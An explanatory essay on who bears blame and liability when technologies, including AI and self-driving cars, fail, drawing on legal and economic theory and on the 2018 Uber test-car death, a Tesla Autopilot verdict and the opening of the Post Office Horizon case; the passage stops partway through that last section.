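# Who Answers When a Technology Fails: Blame, Liability and the Risks of AI

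## The argument that risk-takers should answer for failure

When a technology fails badly, the people who suffer are often not the ones who chose to take the risk. Managers and engineers choose a design, shareholders and customers share the gains, an operator close to the machine takes the blame, and victims, insurers or taxpayers pay for the damage. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have long argued over whether those who take a risk should answer for it when it goes wrong. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, because the company that builds an AI system (the developer) and the company that puts it to use (the deployer) could cause more harm than either could pay for.

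For any particular failure, we can ask who chose the risk, who gained from it, who took the blame and who paid. In April 2010, an explosion on a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) describes engineers who got their managers' approval for riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards called for, and a federal agency that was supposed to both promote and police drilling. Many of the risky decisions saved BP and its contractors time and money. A presidential commission found fault with three companies and the regulators but named no individual culprits. The government made BP responsible for the clean-up and for compensating victims, though Thompson doubted that the total legal liability would ever match the damage. The Gulf's fishing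 and tourist businesses lost income even though they had no part in choosing the risk.

### Causing harm, being to blame, answering for it and paying for it

The word "responsible" covers several conditions, and a person can meet one without meeting the others. A person causes a harm if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. Many people meet that test after any accident, and most of them did nothing wrong.

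Blame also requires fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which people are to blame for harms that their own faulty actions caused. A bullet helps cause a shooting, but nobody blames it. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van causes the injury but is not to blame for it.

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. This definition roughly follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose scheme Cooper and colleagues set out. In it, an actor answers to a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee, that can ask questions, pass judgment and possibly impose sanctions.

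Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. The law can place that duty on a party who did nothing wrong, for instance because that party has the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often treat liability as the whole of responsibility and overlook the need to explain what happened. A company that settles a lawsuit confidentially has paid, but the public may never learn who decided what.

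### Four grounds for the principle

Why should the person who takes a risk answer for it? The plainest reason is fairness: whoever takes the gain should take the loss. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, give this idea its best-known modern form. "Skin in the game" is their phrase for a decision-maker's own exposure to the harm that a decision may do. They present it as a constraint on every moral theory, whichever one turns out to be right: distrust anyone who appeals to a theory to justify keeping the benefits of a risk while somebody else carries the cost. They find the same symmetry in "an eye for an eye", in the golden rule and in Kant's universal law, and they admit that the wordings do not survive literal reading. (The golden rule would license a person who wants a kiss from a stranger to go and kiss the stranger.)

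Deterrence is the economist's reason. People who do not bear the cost of a risk take more of it, a tendency called moral hazard. Taleb and Sandis express the incentive as a formula. Suppose a manager receives a fraction γ of the profit in every good year, gives nothing back in a bad year, and loses the job after the first bad year. If good years come with probability F and bring an average profit E, the manager can expect to collect, over a long enough career,

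γ × E × F / (1 − F)

The last factor is the expected number of good years before the first bad one. The expression does not include the size of the loss. A manager with a 10% share might choose between two hypothetical strategies. The first earns $10 million in 90 years out of 100 and loses $20 million in each of the other 10. It makes $7 million a year on average, and the manager expects $9 million in total. The second earns $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and loses $2 billion in the other one. It loses about $10 million a year on average, yet the manager expects $99 million in total. A rational and selfish manager picks the second strategy, which makes the manager look very successful until it ruins the firm.

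Another reason to hold risk-takers responsible is that they know more about the risks. A builder knows more about a house than the client does, and can most easily hide a saving in the foundation. Inspection helps only so much, because hiding a risk is easier than finding it. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same argument about AI in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He says developers know the capabilities and weak points of their own systems better than a regulator can, so the law should give them a reason to use that knowledge. The argument is weaker for new technology than for houses, because perhaps nobody knows the odds of a rare disaster. Taleb and Sandis concede this, but make a narrower claim that is harder to dispute, which is that the decision-maker at least knows which disasters would leave him unharmed.

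Their most distinctive argument is that penalties remove bad risk-takers from positions where they can take more risks. Bad drivers tend to crash, and crashes eventually take them off the road. An unskilled forecaster who has to bet on his forecasts goes bankrupt and stops forecasting. Economists usually discuss penalties as a way to change behaviour, but removal works even if the reckless never learn anything.

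Taleb and Sandis illustrate the argument with a rule about 3,800 years old. In their paraphrase, the code of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. Under this rule, a builder who saves money by skimping on the foundations also bears the loss if the house collapses and kills its owner. He knows whether the foundations are sound, the penalty gives him a strong reason to build them properly, and it prevents him from building again if he does not and the owner dies. Taleb and Sandis do not want the rule taken literally. They cite the Talmud's reading of "an eye for an eye" as a rule about compensation, because under a literal reading a blind man could put out other people's eyes with impunity.

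They call it "the best risk-management rule ever" but do not examine its results, and they give no figures on Babylonian houses. They also cite research on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result, so they describe personal exposure as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The filter also needs failures that are frequent and survivable. Crashes gradually remove bad drivers from the roads, but if a technology's first serious failure is a catastrophe, the filter acts too late. A fine on a company falls on its shareholders and may not affect the reckless manager.

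### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

Courts apply the principle through several rules rather than in Hammurabi's form. These rules differ in what a victim has to prove and whom the victim can sue.

Negligence liability requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care. If a driver in an SUV runs somebody over, Weil points out, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Courts examine how carefully people do something and mostly don't consider whether they should do it at all. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a court that checks whether the developer ran the customary safety tests, without considering whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands.

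Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. American law applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that put others at serious risk even when done carefully. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay if flying rubble injures a neighbour, and the owner of a pet tiger must pay if it bites someone. Because precautions do not remove this liability, the rule gives people a reason to consider whether to blast or keep a tiger at all.

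Vicarious liability is liability for the wrongs of someone acting on one's behalf. If a delivery driver on his rounds carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the delivery firm. The firm chose the driver, the schedule and the van, and it probably has more money than the driver.

### Why a company discounts harm that it cannot pay for

Each of these rules assumes that the defendant can pay. A party is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with only $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions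 of dollars in damage.

Let H be the harm, A the company's assets and p the probability of the disaster in a given year. If H is smaller than A, the company pays H. If H is larger, the company pays A, goes bankrupt, and leaves the victims to absorb the remainder, H − A. Its payment is therefore whichever is smaller, written min(H, A), and the expected cost that it weighs each year is

p × min(H, A)

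while the expected cost to society is p × H.

Now suppose H is $100 billion, A is $10 billion and p is 1% a year. A safeguard costing $200 million a year would eliminate the risk.

| Per year | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $200 million | $200 million |
| Net result of buying it | gain of $800 million | loss of $100 million |

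The company does not buy the safeguard, even if its managers mean no harm and know p and H exactly. The safeguard would be worth buying only if the company had at least $20 billion to lose. Once H exceeds A, further increases in H do not affect the company's sum, which is still $100 million whether the harm is $200 billion or $1 trillion.

Shavell distinguishes two resulting errors: a company may take too little care, as in this example, or it may take up an activity it should have avoided. Suppose no safeguard existed, and the product earned its maker $500 million a year but benefited no one else. The maker would weigh that income against $100 million and go ahead, even though the activity does more harm than good.

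Shavell argues that, counterintuitively, the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $60 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the company only half of its $100 million expected payment, so the company declines to buy it. Under negligence, if courts regard the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it frees the company from liability and saves the full $100 million, so the company buys it. Shavell's argument, like this example, makes the simplifying assumption that spending on care does not reduce the money available for damages. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses his ranking for cases where care costs money rather than effort. In Shavell's model, a company with little enough to lose stops taking proper care under either rule.

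Insurance could cover the harm that poor defendants can't pay for, but they have little reason to buy it. When Shavell's man with $30,000 insures against $100,000 of liability, seven-tenths of his premium covers losses that would otherwise have fallen on his victims. For the company above, the proportion is nine-tenths. Governments can make insurance compulsory, so that the company pays for the whole expected harm through its premium, but this improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. An insurer can check that a plant has a backup valve, but will find it much harder to check how well the plant trains its operators. A fully insured company then has less reason to train them than one with its own money at stake.

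Shavell's other remedies all have drawbacks. Regulation can require a safeguard directly, but only if the regulator knows which safeguard to require. Extending liability to a parent company or to shareholders makes more assets available to pay damages, and reduces risk if those parties can control the company. The threat of prison may deter people whom the loss of the company's assets would not, but it is expensive for society. A minimum-assets rule can exclude owners who are willing to pay for the risk they create. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are rare, have expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule demanding $2 million in assets would turn away owners who would have been willing to cover that $100,000. Shavell (2005) returns to this drawback in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noting that such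 requirements can improve decisions about risk but can also keep some poorer parties out of activities that they ought to be free to pursue.

### Scapegoats and the problem of many hands

Answering for failure involves blame as well as money, and blame can also land in the wrong place. Judging when it has requires a standard for where it belongs. A scapegoat is a person or thing that receives a much larger share of the blame than its share of control over the failure. To identify one, we can list the decisions that could have prevented the harm and ask, for each, who had the authority to decide differently, who had the information, and what alternatives were really open. We can then compare who had control with who is named in the headlines and the charge sheet.

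Nobody can measure control precisely, so the test catches only large mismatches. A scapegoat does not have to be innocent. A technician who skipped a check may deserve some blame, but he is still a scapegoat if he takes nearly all of it while the managers who halved the time for checks take none. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a special case, in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system that he or she barely controlled. A machine can also be a scapegoat. Someone who says "the computer did it" is blaming something that made no moral choice and cannot be punished. Cooper and colleagues also note that people who hear one explanation for an error tend to stop looking for others.

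The test is hard to apply in large organisations, where control seldom sits in one place. Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 article about government. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. No single person decides everything about a company's software. Separate teams build separate modules, the finished program depends on other people's programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware or in how hardware and code interact. Machine learning involves even more people, according to Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum. One group picks the data, another trains the model, and a third company adapts it. A bias that entered with the data can grow at every later step. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such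 a harm technically difficult but feasible.

Thompson does not think that many hands excuse everybody. His best argument is against the plea "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which is often true in an organisation. If the plea excuses one official, it also excuses anyone who would have replaced him, so nobody is responsible for a decision that somebody certainly made. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other act been sufficient to bring about the result. He is also strict about ignorance. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular step, if he should have known that crews under heavy pressure to finish fast tend to skip steps.

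How much individual responsibility this recovers is disputed. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in joint action. Thompson holds that even when each person has received a due share, the shares may not account for the whole disaster. His remedy is to give named people the job of overseeing an organisation's structure, so that in future a particular person has failed if a known defect remains. This is harder to do after an inquiry that avoids blaming individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to assign individual blame, partly because its leaders feared that a list of bad actors would split it. It wrote instead of a "failure of imagination", which is too vague to show how anyone's job should change.

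Organisations also deliberately deflect blame. Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that blame avoidance shapes how public bodies work. One reason is that bad news attracts more attention than good, so an official gains more by escaping blame than by earning credit. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) groups the methods into three types. Officeholders can delegate, so that a contractor or an agency is formally responsible when something goes wrong. They can adopt fixed procedures, so that no decision depends on anyone's discretion. Or they can try to change perceptions with excuses and spin, which is most of what they can still do once the story has broken.

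The 2007 study used two British exam failures to test a prediction about that last phase, that officials first deny the problem, then admit the problem but deny responsibility, then admit both. In Scotland in 2000, 16,748 candidates out of about 147,000 had missing or incorrect results. In England in 2002, a dispute over grade boundaries led to more than 90,000 candidates having their work regraded. The researchers coded officials' statements over roughly 100 days of newspaper coverage. Ministers took between two and three weeks to admit both the problem and their responsibility, which broadly fits the theory, although neither case began with outright denial. Leaders of the exam bodies were the first to leave their posts. The chief executive of the Scottish exam agency left two days after results day, and the chair of the English regulator left about four weeks before the education secretary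 resigned.

Two episodes involving British officeholders are weak evidence for any claim about technology companies, and they don't establish the officeholders' motives. Brendan Boerbaitz, in a review also titled *The Blame Game*, objects that an official who delegates to avoid blame looks the same as one who delegates because specialists do the work better. The scapegoat test has the advantage that it can be applied without knowing anyone's motives. Hood adds that blame can be useful, because a public quarrel over who did what can help establish who was responsible.

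### Objections

Two equally reckless drivers speed down the same street, and a pedestrian steps out in front of one of them. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made such cases famous in the 1970s under the name moral luck. If chance alone separates a company whose product kills from an equally careless rival, it seems arbitrary to hold only the unlucky one responsible. Taleb and Sandis report that Williams held the driver who kills guilty of something worse, while Kantians would hold both drivers liable only for reckless driving. Taleb and Sandis themselves think the wrong lies in taking the risk, so certain kinds of reckless driving are as bad as manslaughter whether or not anybody dies. They also deny that a low chance of harm excuses a risk taken repeatedly. An act with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a tragedy has about a 63% chance of causing at least one if it is performed 1,000 times.

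This reply has an unstated consequence. If the wrong lies in the risk, a builder whose rotten foundations happen to hold deserves the same sanction as one whose house falls, yet Hammurabi's rule punishes only the second. A better answer separates blame from payment. Blame should depend on how good the decision was, given what the person knew or should have known. The duty to pay can depend on the outcome without condemning anyone for bad luck, because strict liability does not imply fault. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the party who chose the risk has a weaker claim to escape it than a bystander who did not.

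A stronger objection is that the maker shouldn't bear the whole loss when everyone shares in the benefits. Cheap electricity and new medicines help millions of people who will never pay for the accidents. Part of the reply is that liability raises prices, so customers who benefit help compensate the victims. That works less well for benefits that nobody can charge for. Weil accepts that companies will do too little AI safety research even if they must pay for all the harm they cause, because the findings also help their competitors, and he would have governments fund such work with prizes and subsidies. A subsidy rewards the benefit without weakening the incentive to avoid harm, whereas immunity from lawsuits would reward the company by leaving the people it harms to bear the losses.

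Others worry that heavy liability would make companies too cautious. Weil answers that if a product's benefits greatly exceed its expected harm, the maker can pay for the harm and continue at much the same pace. Liability starts to hold the maker back when the expected harm is close to the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This reasoning holds if damages roughly match the harm and the maker captures most of the benefit in revenue, but neither is guaranteed. One of Weil's own examples complicates his argument. He thinks American rules almost entirely stifled nuclear power, which has proved much safer than coal or gas. He blames the whole legal regime, which capped liability and relied heavily on detailed regulation, so the case does not show that liability alone stifles useful technology, but it does show that a society can lose more from caution than it gains.

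The principle is weakest against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue or be sued, such as human extinction. Even a disaster that killed a million people would be an uninsurable risk, one so large that it would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any insurance policy it could plausibly hold. If the courts have stopped working, A in the formula is effectively zero. Personal exposure does not help much either. An executive who would die along with everyone else has as much skin in the game as Hammurabi's laws could require, but a selfish one would weigh only his own death against his private gain and ignore the deaths of the other eight billion people. For such harms, risk-takers have to answer before the catastrophe, through regulation or, as Weil proposes, through punitive damages (money beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter) after a near miss, an incident with limited harm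 that could have become a catastrophe.

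## The Uber test-car death of 2018: the safety driver is blamed

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster, named her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, paid by Uber to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez over the death.

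The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists Vasquez's inattention first among the causes. It also describes a series of decisions at Uber that made her inattention more likely or more dangerous.

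### What the car detected

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. But the software did not correctly classify her or predict her path.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the final report, describes how the software made its predictions. The software first labelled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

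Each time the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it had to start its prediction again. The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
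|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

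The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it was too late for that. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the driver could take over, but it didn't alert the driver when that second began. After the second had passed, it braked as hard as Uber allowed only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Vasquez therefore got her first warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

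Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. The worry had some basis, because Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

On a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the emergency began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment, instead of pausing for one second, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Most of the chance to save her was lost in the four seconds before the emergency began, while the labels were changing.

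The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which could recognise pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its brakes avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and the simulations assumed perfect sensors. Still, the incompatibility could be solved, because after the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority.

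### What Vasquez was doing, and what Uber had decided

Police obtained records showing that a television show was streaming to Vasquez's phone throughout the trip. Footage from a camera facing her showed that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final look down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds, almost exactly the period in which the software was failing to identify Herzberg. Vasquez told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log unusual events. The tablet had no record of her using it.

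The safety driver could have seen Herzberg. In a test four nights later, a police officer spotted a stand-in from 637 feet away, which a car covers in nearly ten seconds at 45 mph. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how early a real driver would have seen her. But the line of sight was clear, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact.

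Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. Investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of it. Uber's main protection had been a second employee in each car, who logged events on a laptop while the first watched the road. In autumn 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). Vasquez began working alone less than five months before the crash.

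Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely looked at the footage. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Arizona did not ask companies for a safety application before they tested on its roads, and the federal government left safety self-assessments voluntary.

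The NTSB also listed Herzberg's own conduct as a contributing factor. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, against Arizona law, and blood tests showed methamphetamine. Yet brick paving on the median looked like a path to the place where she crossed, though signs there told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

### The charge and the settlement

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case said she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

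Blaming Vasquez did not necessarily save Uber any money. She was its employee, so under vicarious liability a court could have made Uber pay for her carelessness as well as its own. Criminal guilt does not pass up to an employer's managers in the same way. The secret settlement also let Uber pay without explaining anything, and the public learned about the missing second driver and the disabled brakes mainly from the accident investigation.

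### Why investigators avoid blame, and what that costs victims

The NTSB does not assign fault. Its regulations describe investigations as fact-finding with no opposing parties, and a federal statute bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This helps investigators, who need engineers to speak freely and companies to hand over data, because both are less likely to do so if what they provide may be used in court. Uber gave investigators its sensor data and replayed the last seconds before the crash for them. Investigators also look for every condition that might be worth changing, in this case including a strip of decorative paving, while a court looks for somebody who broke a duty.

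Victims bear much of the burden. A family that sues cannot show the jury the NTSB's conclusion that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. It can use the investigators' factual records, but it has to hire its own experts to prove what those facts mean. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled before the agency had published even a preliminary report. They also had no part in the investigation, although Uber did. The three-person group that examined the car's automation consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and an adviser from Volvo. The companies' technical knowledge was useful, but Uber's own decisions were in question. The NTSB could only recommend changes, and it could not make Uber compensate anyone.

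The separation is also incomplete, because the agency must name a "probable cause", which looks like a verdict to most readers. In this case it named the driver's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's failures only as contributing factors. Under the statute, the criticism of Uber can't be used in a damages trial, but newspapers can still report that the driver caused the crash.

### The moral crumple zone

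Vasquez's case looks like an instance of the moral crumple zone. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the idea after the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. She argues that an operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology in a similar way, whether or not anybody planned it. She developed the idea from two older accidents.

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and the cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level around the core. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and turned off emergency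 pumps. Plant managers had known about the trouble with the pipes for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed "human error", meaning the operators' errors and not those of the managers or the control room's designers.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The correct response to such a stall is to push the nose down. But the aircraft was tilted so steeply that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers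 supervising highly automated Airbuses and had little practice flying by hand. American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The machine's operators had no way to see the malfunction, and the story became public almost two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident in which they seemed to have a chance to act.

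These cases explain the pattern well, but Elish chose them to illustrate it, so they can't show how common it is. Official investigators of both older accidents also described faults in design, training or management, and the narrower focus on the operators came largely from the headlines. Elish reports that soon after the Tempe crash, the police chief told a journalist that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charging the driver. Elish wrote before the indictment, and the prosecution went much as her theory would predict.

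The technology still looked partly at fault. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months, Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there, and the NTSB described the software's failures in detail. The focus on Vasquez most benefited the managers who had designed the tests.

### Would jurors blame the operator?

Elish studied news coverage, while Avery tested the idea experimentally in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. He recruited participants online, all American citizens eligible for jury service. The first 30 read 16 short reports of crashes involving a car that mostly drove itself. Before each crash, the AI had told the human to take over, which Avery calls a handoff. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the conditions were and how long the driver had been in control before the crash. Participants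 rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

The average answer was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28. Avery then replaced "the AI" with its developers for a second group of 30, whose answers averaged 12.5, and with the company that created it for a third, whose answers averaged 15.4. Another 35 people each read one report and answered 14 questions about cause, blame, legal liability and related ideas. They put most of the responsibility on the driver whichever word Avery used.

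Avery calls this "fumble bias", but these results alone don't show a bias. The scale has no correct answer to compare them with, and in some of the reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before crashing, so blaming that driver seems sensible.

His second experiment is better because it has a comparison group. He asked 130 people to read about a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail on charges that came to nothing, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Half read that an AI had recommended the amount, and half that a human expert had. On a scale where 0 meant the judge was entirely at fault, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert. The second figure was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Participants therefore put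 about nine points more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was an AI. If the type of adviser made no real difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Avery's explanation is that people look for somebody capable of doing wrong. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity for the task at 17.6 out of 100, the expert's at 50.5 and the judge's at 63.4. They tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher, but the correlation was weak, and the analysis appears to treat each participant's two ratings as if they came from two different people. In a follow-up with 80 people, Avery told half of them that research shows handoffs set the human up to fail. That half averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the rest. The difference may show that education helps, or only that participants gave the answer they had been prompted to give.

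Avery acknowledges that a deliberating jury might reach different conclusions from individuals answering alone, and that he tested only handoffs, in two settings. His driving experiment also differs importantly from the Tempe crash because his drivers had been told to take over, whereas Vasquez was supposed to notice the danger herself, and the software alerted her too late to matter.

His judge formally makes the final decision but almost never departs from the AI's recommendation. In 2026 the philosopher David Danks warned about people in this sort of position, who must sign off on AI decisions they have no time to check. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 240 decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check at most 48 and has to approve the other 192 without one. When one of her decisions goes wrong, the records identify her as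 the person who approved it, but they may not identify the manager who set the quota.

### How much of the blame was misplaced?

Vasquez deserved a substantial share of the blame. She had far more control than that reviewer, since she could brake or steer at any moment, nothing blocked her view, and watching the road was her main task. Automation complacency explains a wandering gaze better than it explains streaming a television show, which Uber's phone policy prohibited.

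But the scapegoat test compares her share of the blame with her share of control, and most of the decisions that could have prevented the death were not hers. Uber removed the second driver, did not watch the footage, ran the tests with the Volvo's automatic emergency braking off and put software on public roads that made no allowance for jaywalkers. It had the relevant information, since it had already caught 18 drivers using phones, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. It also had alternatives, which it had adopted by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. It had restored the second driver, turned on the Volvo's automatic braking, removed the one-second pause, changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25.

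The main mistake, then, was to blame only Vasquez. In the NTSB's account, she was careless and the test was badly run. She was guilty, but she was also a scapegoat in the sense that she was the only criminal defendant. Even so, prosecutors might not have been able to convict anyone else. Negligent homicide requires proof that a particular defendant fell grossly short of reasonable care, and Uber's decisions involved several teams, which is again the problem of many hands. A manager could honestly say that he never knew what Vasquez was doing. In Thompson's view, that would not excuse him morally if he knew that other drivers had been using their phones, but a moral failing is not enough for a conviction.

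### A jury divides the fault: Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, which the criminal case could not do. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, reached for it, and drove through a junction into a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

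The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own percentage of such damages, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

More than four-fifths of what Tesla owed was therefore punitive damages. McGee's 67% of the fault came to about $86 million in compensation, far more than most drivers could pay, and he had already settled separately. Blaming the operator does save a company money in a case like this. Uber employed its driver and could have had to pay for her negligence, but McGee was Tesla's customer, so each percentage point of fault that moved from Tesla to him cut the compensation Tesla owed by $1.29 million.

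These jurors assigned Tesla a larger share of the fault than participants in Avery's experiment did. The two figures measure different things, and a single verdict can't refute an experiment. But the jurors had heard weeks of evidence about how Tesla designed and marketed Autopilot, while Avery's participants had read a few sentences. In February 2026, the trial judge refused Tesla's request to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, leaving an appeal as Tesla's remaining option.

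## The Post Office Horizon scandal: users are convicted for software errors

Rafaela Vasquez could have braked, but the people who ran Britain's local post offices had no comparable way to prevent the errors they were blamed for. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese technology firm Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, could enter sales and read totals but could not see how the software calculated them. Horizon repeatedly showed shortfalls when no money was missing. The Post Office made subpostmasters cover these shortfalls with their own money, and hundreds of them were convicted of crimes.

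### How Horizon created false shortfalls

Horizon recorded every transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and entered the result. If Horizon's figure was higher, Horizon showed a shortfall. The cause might be theft, a clerk who gave a customer too much change, or an error in Horizon's figure, and the screen looked the same in each case.

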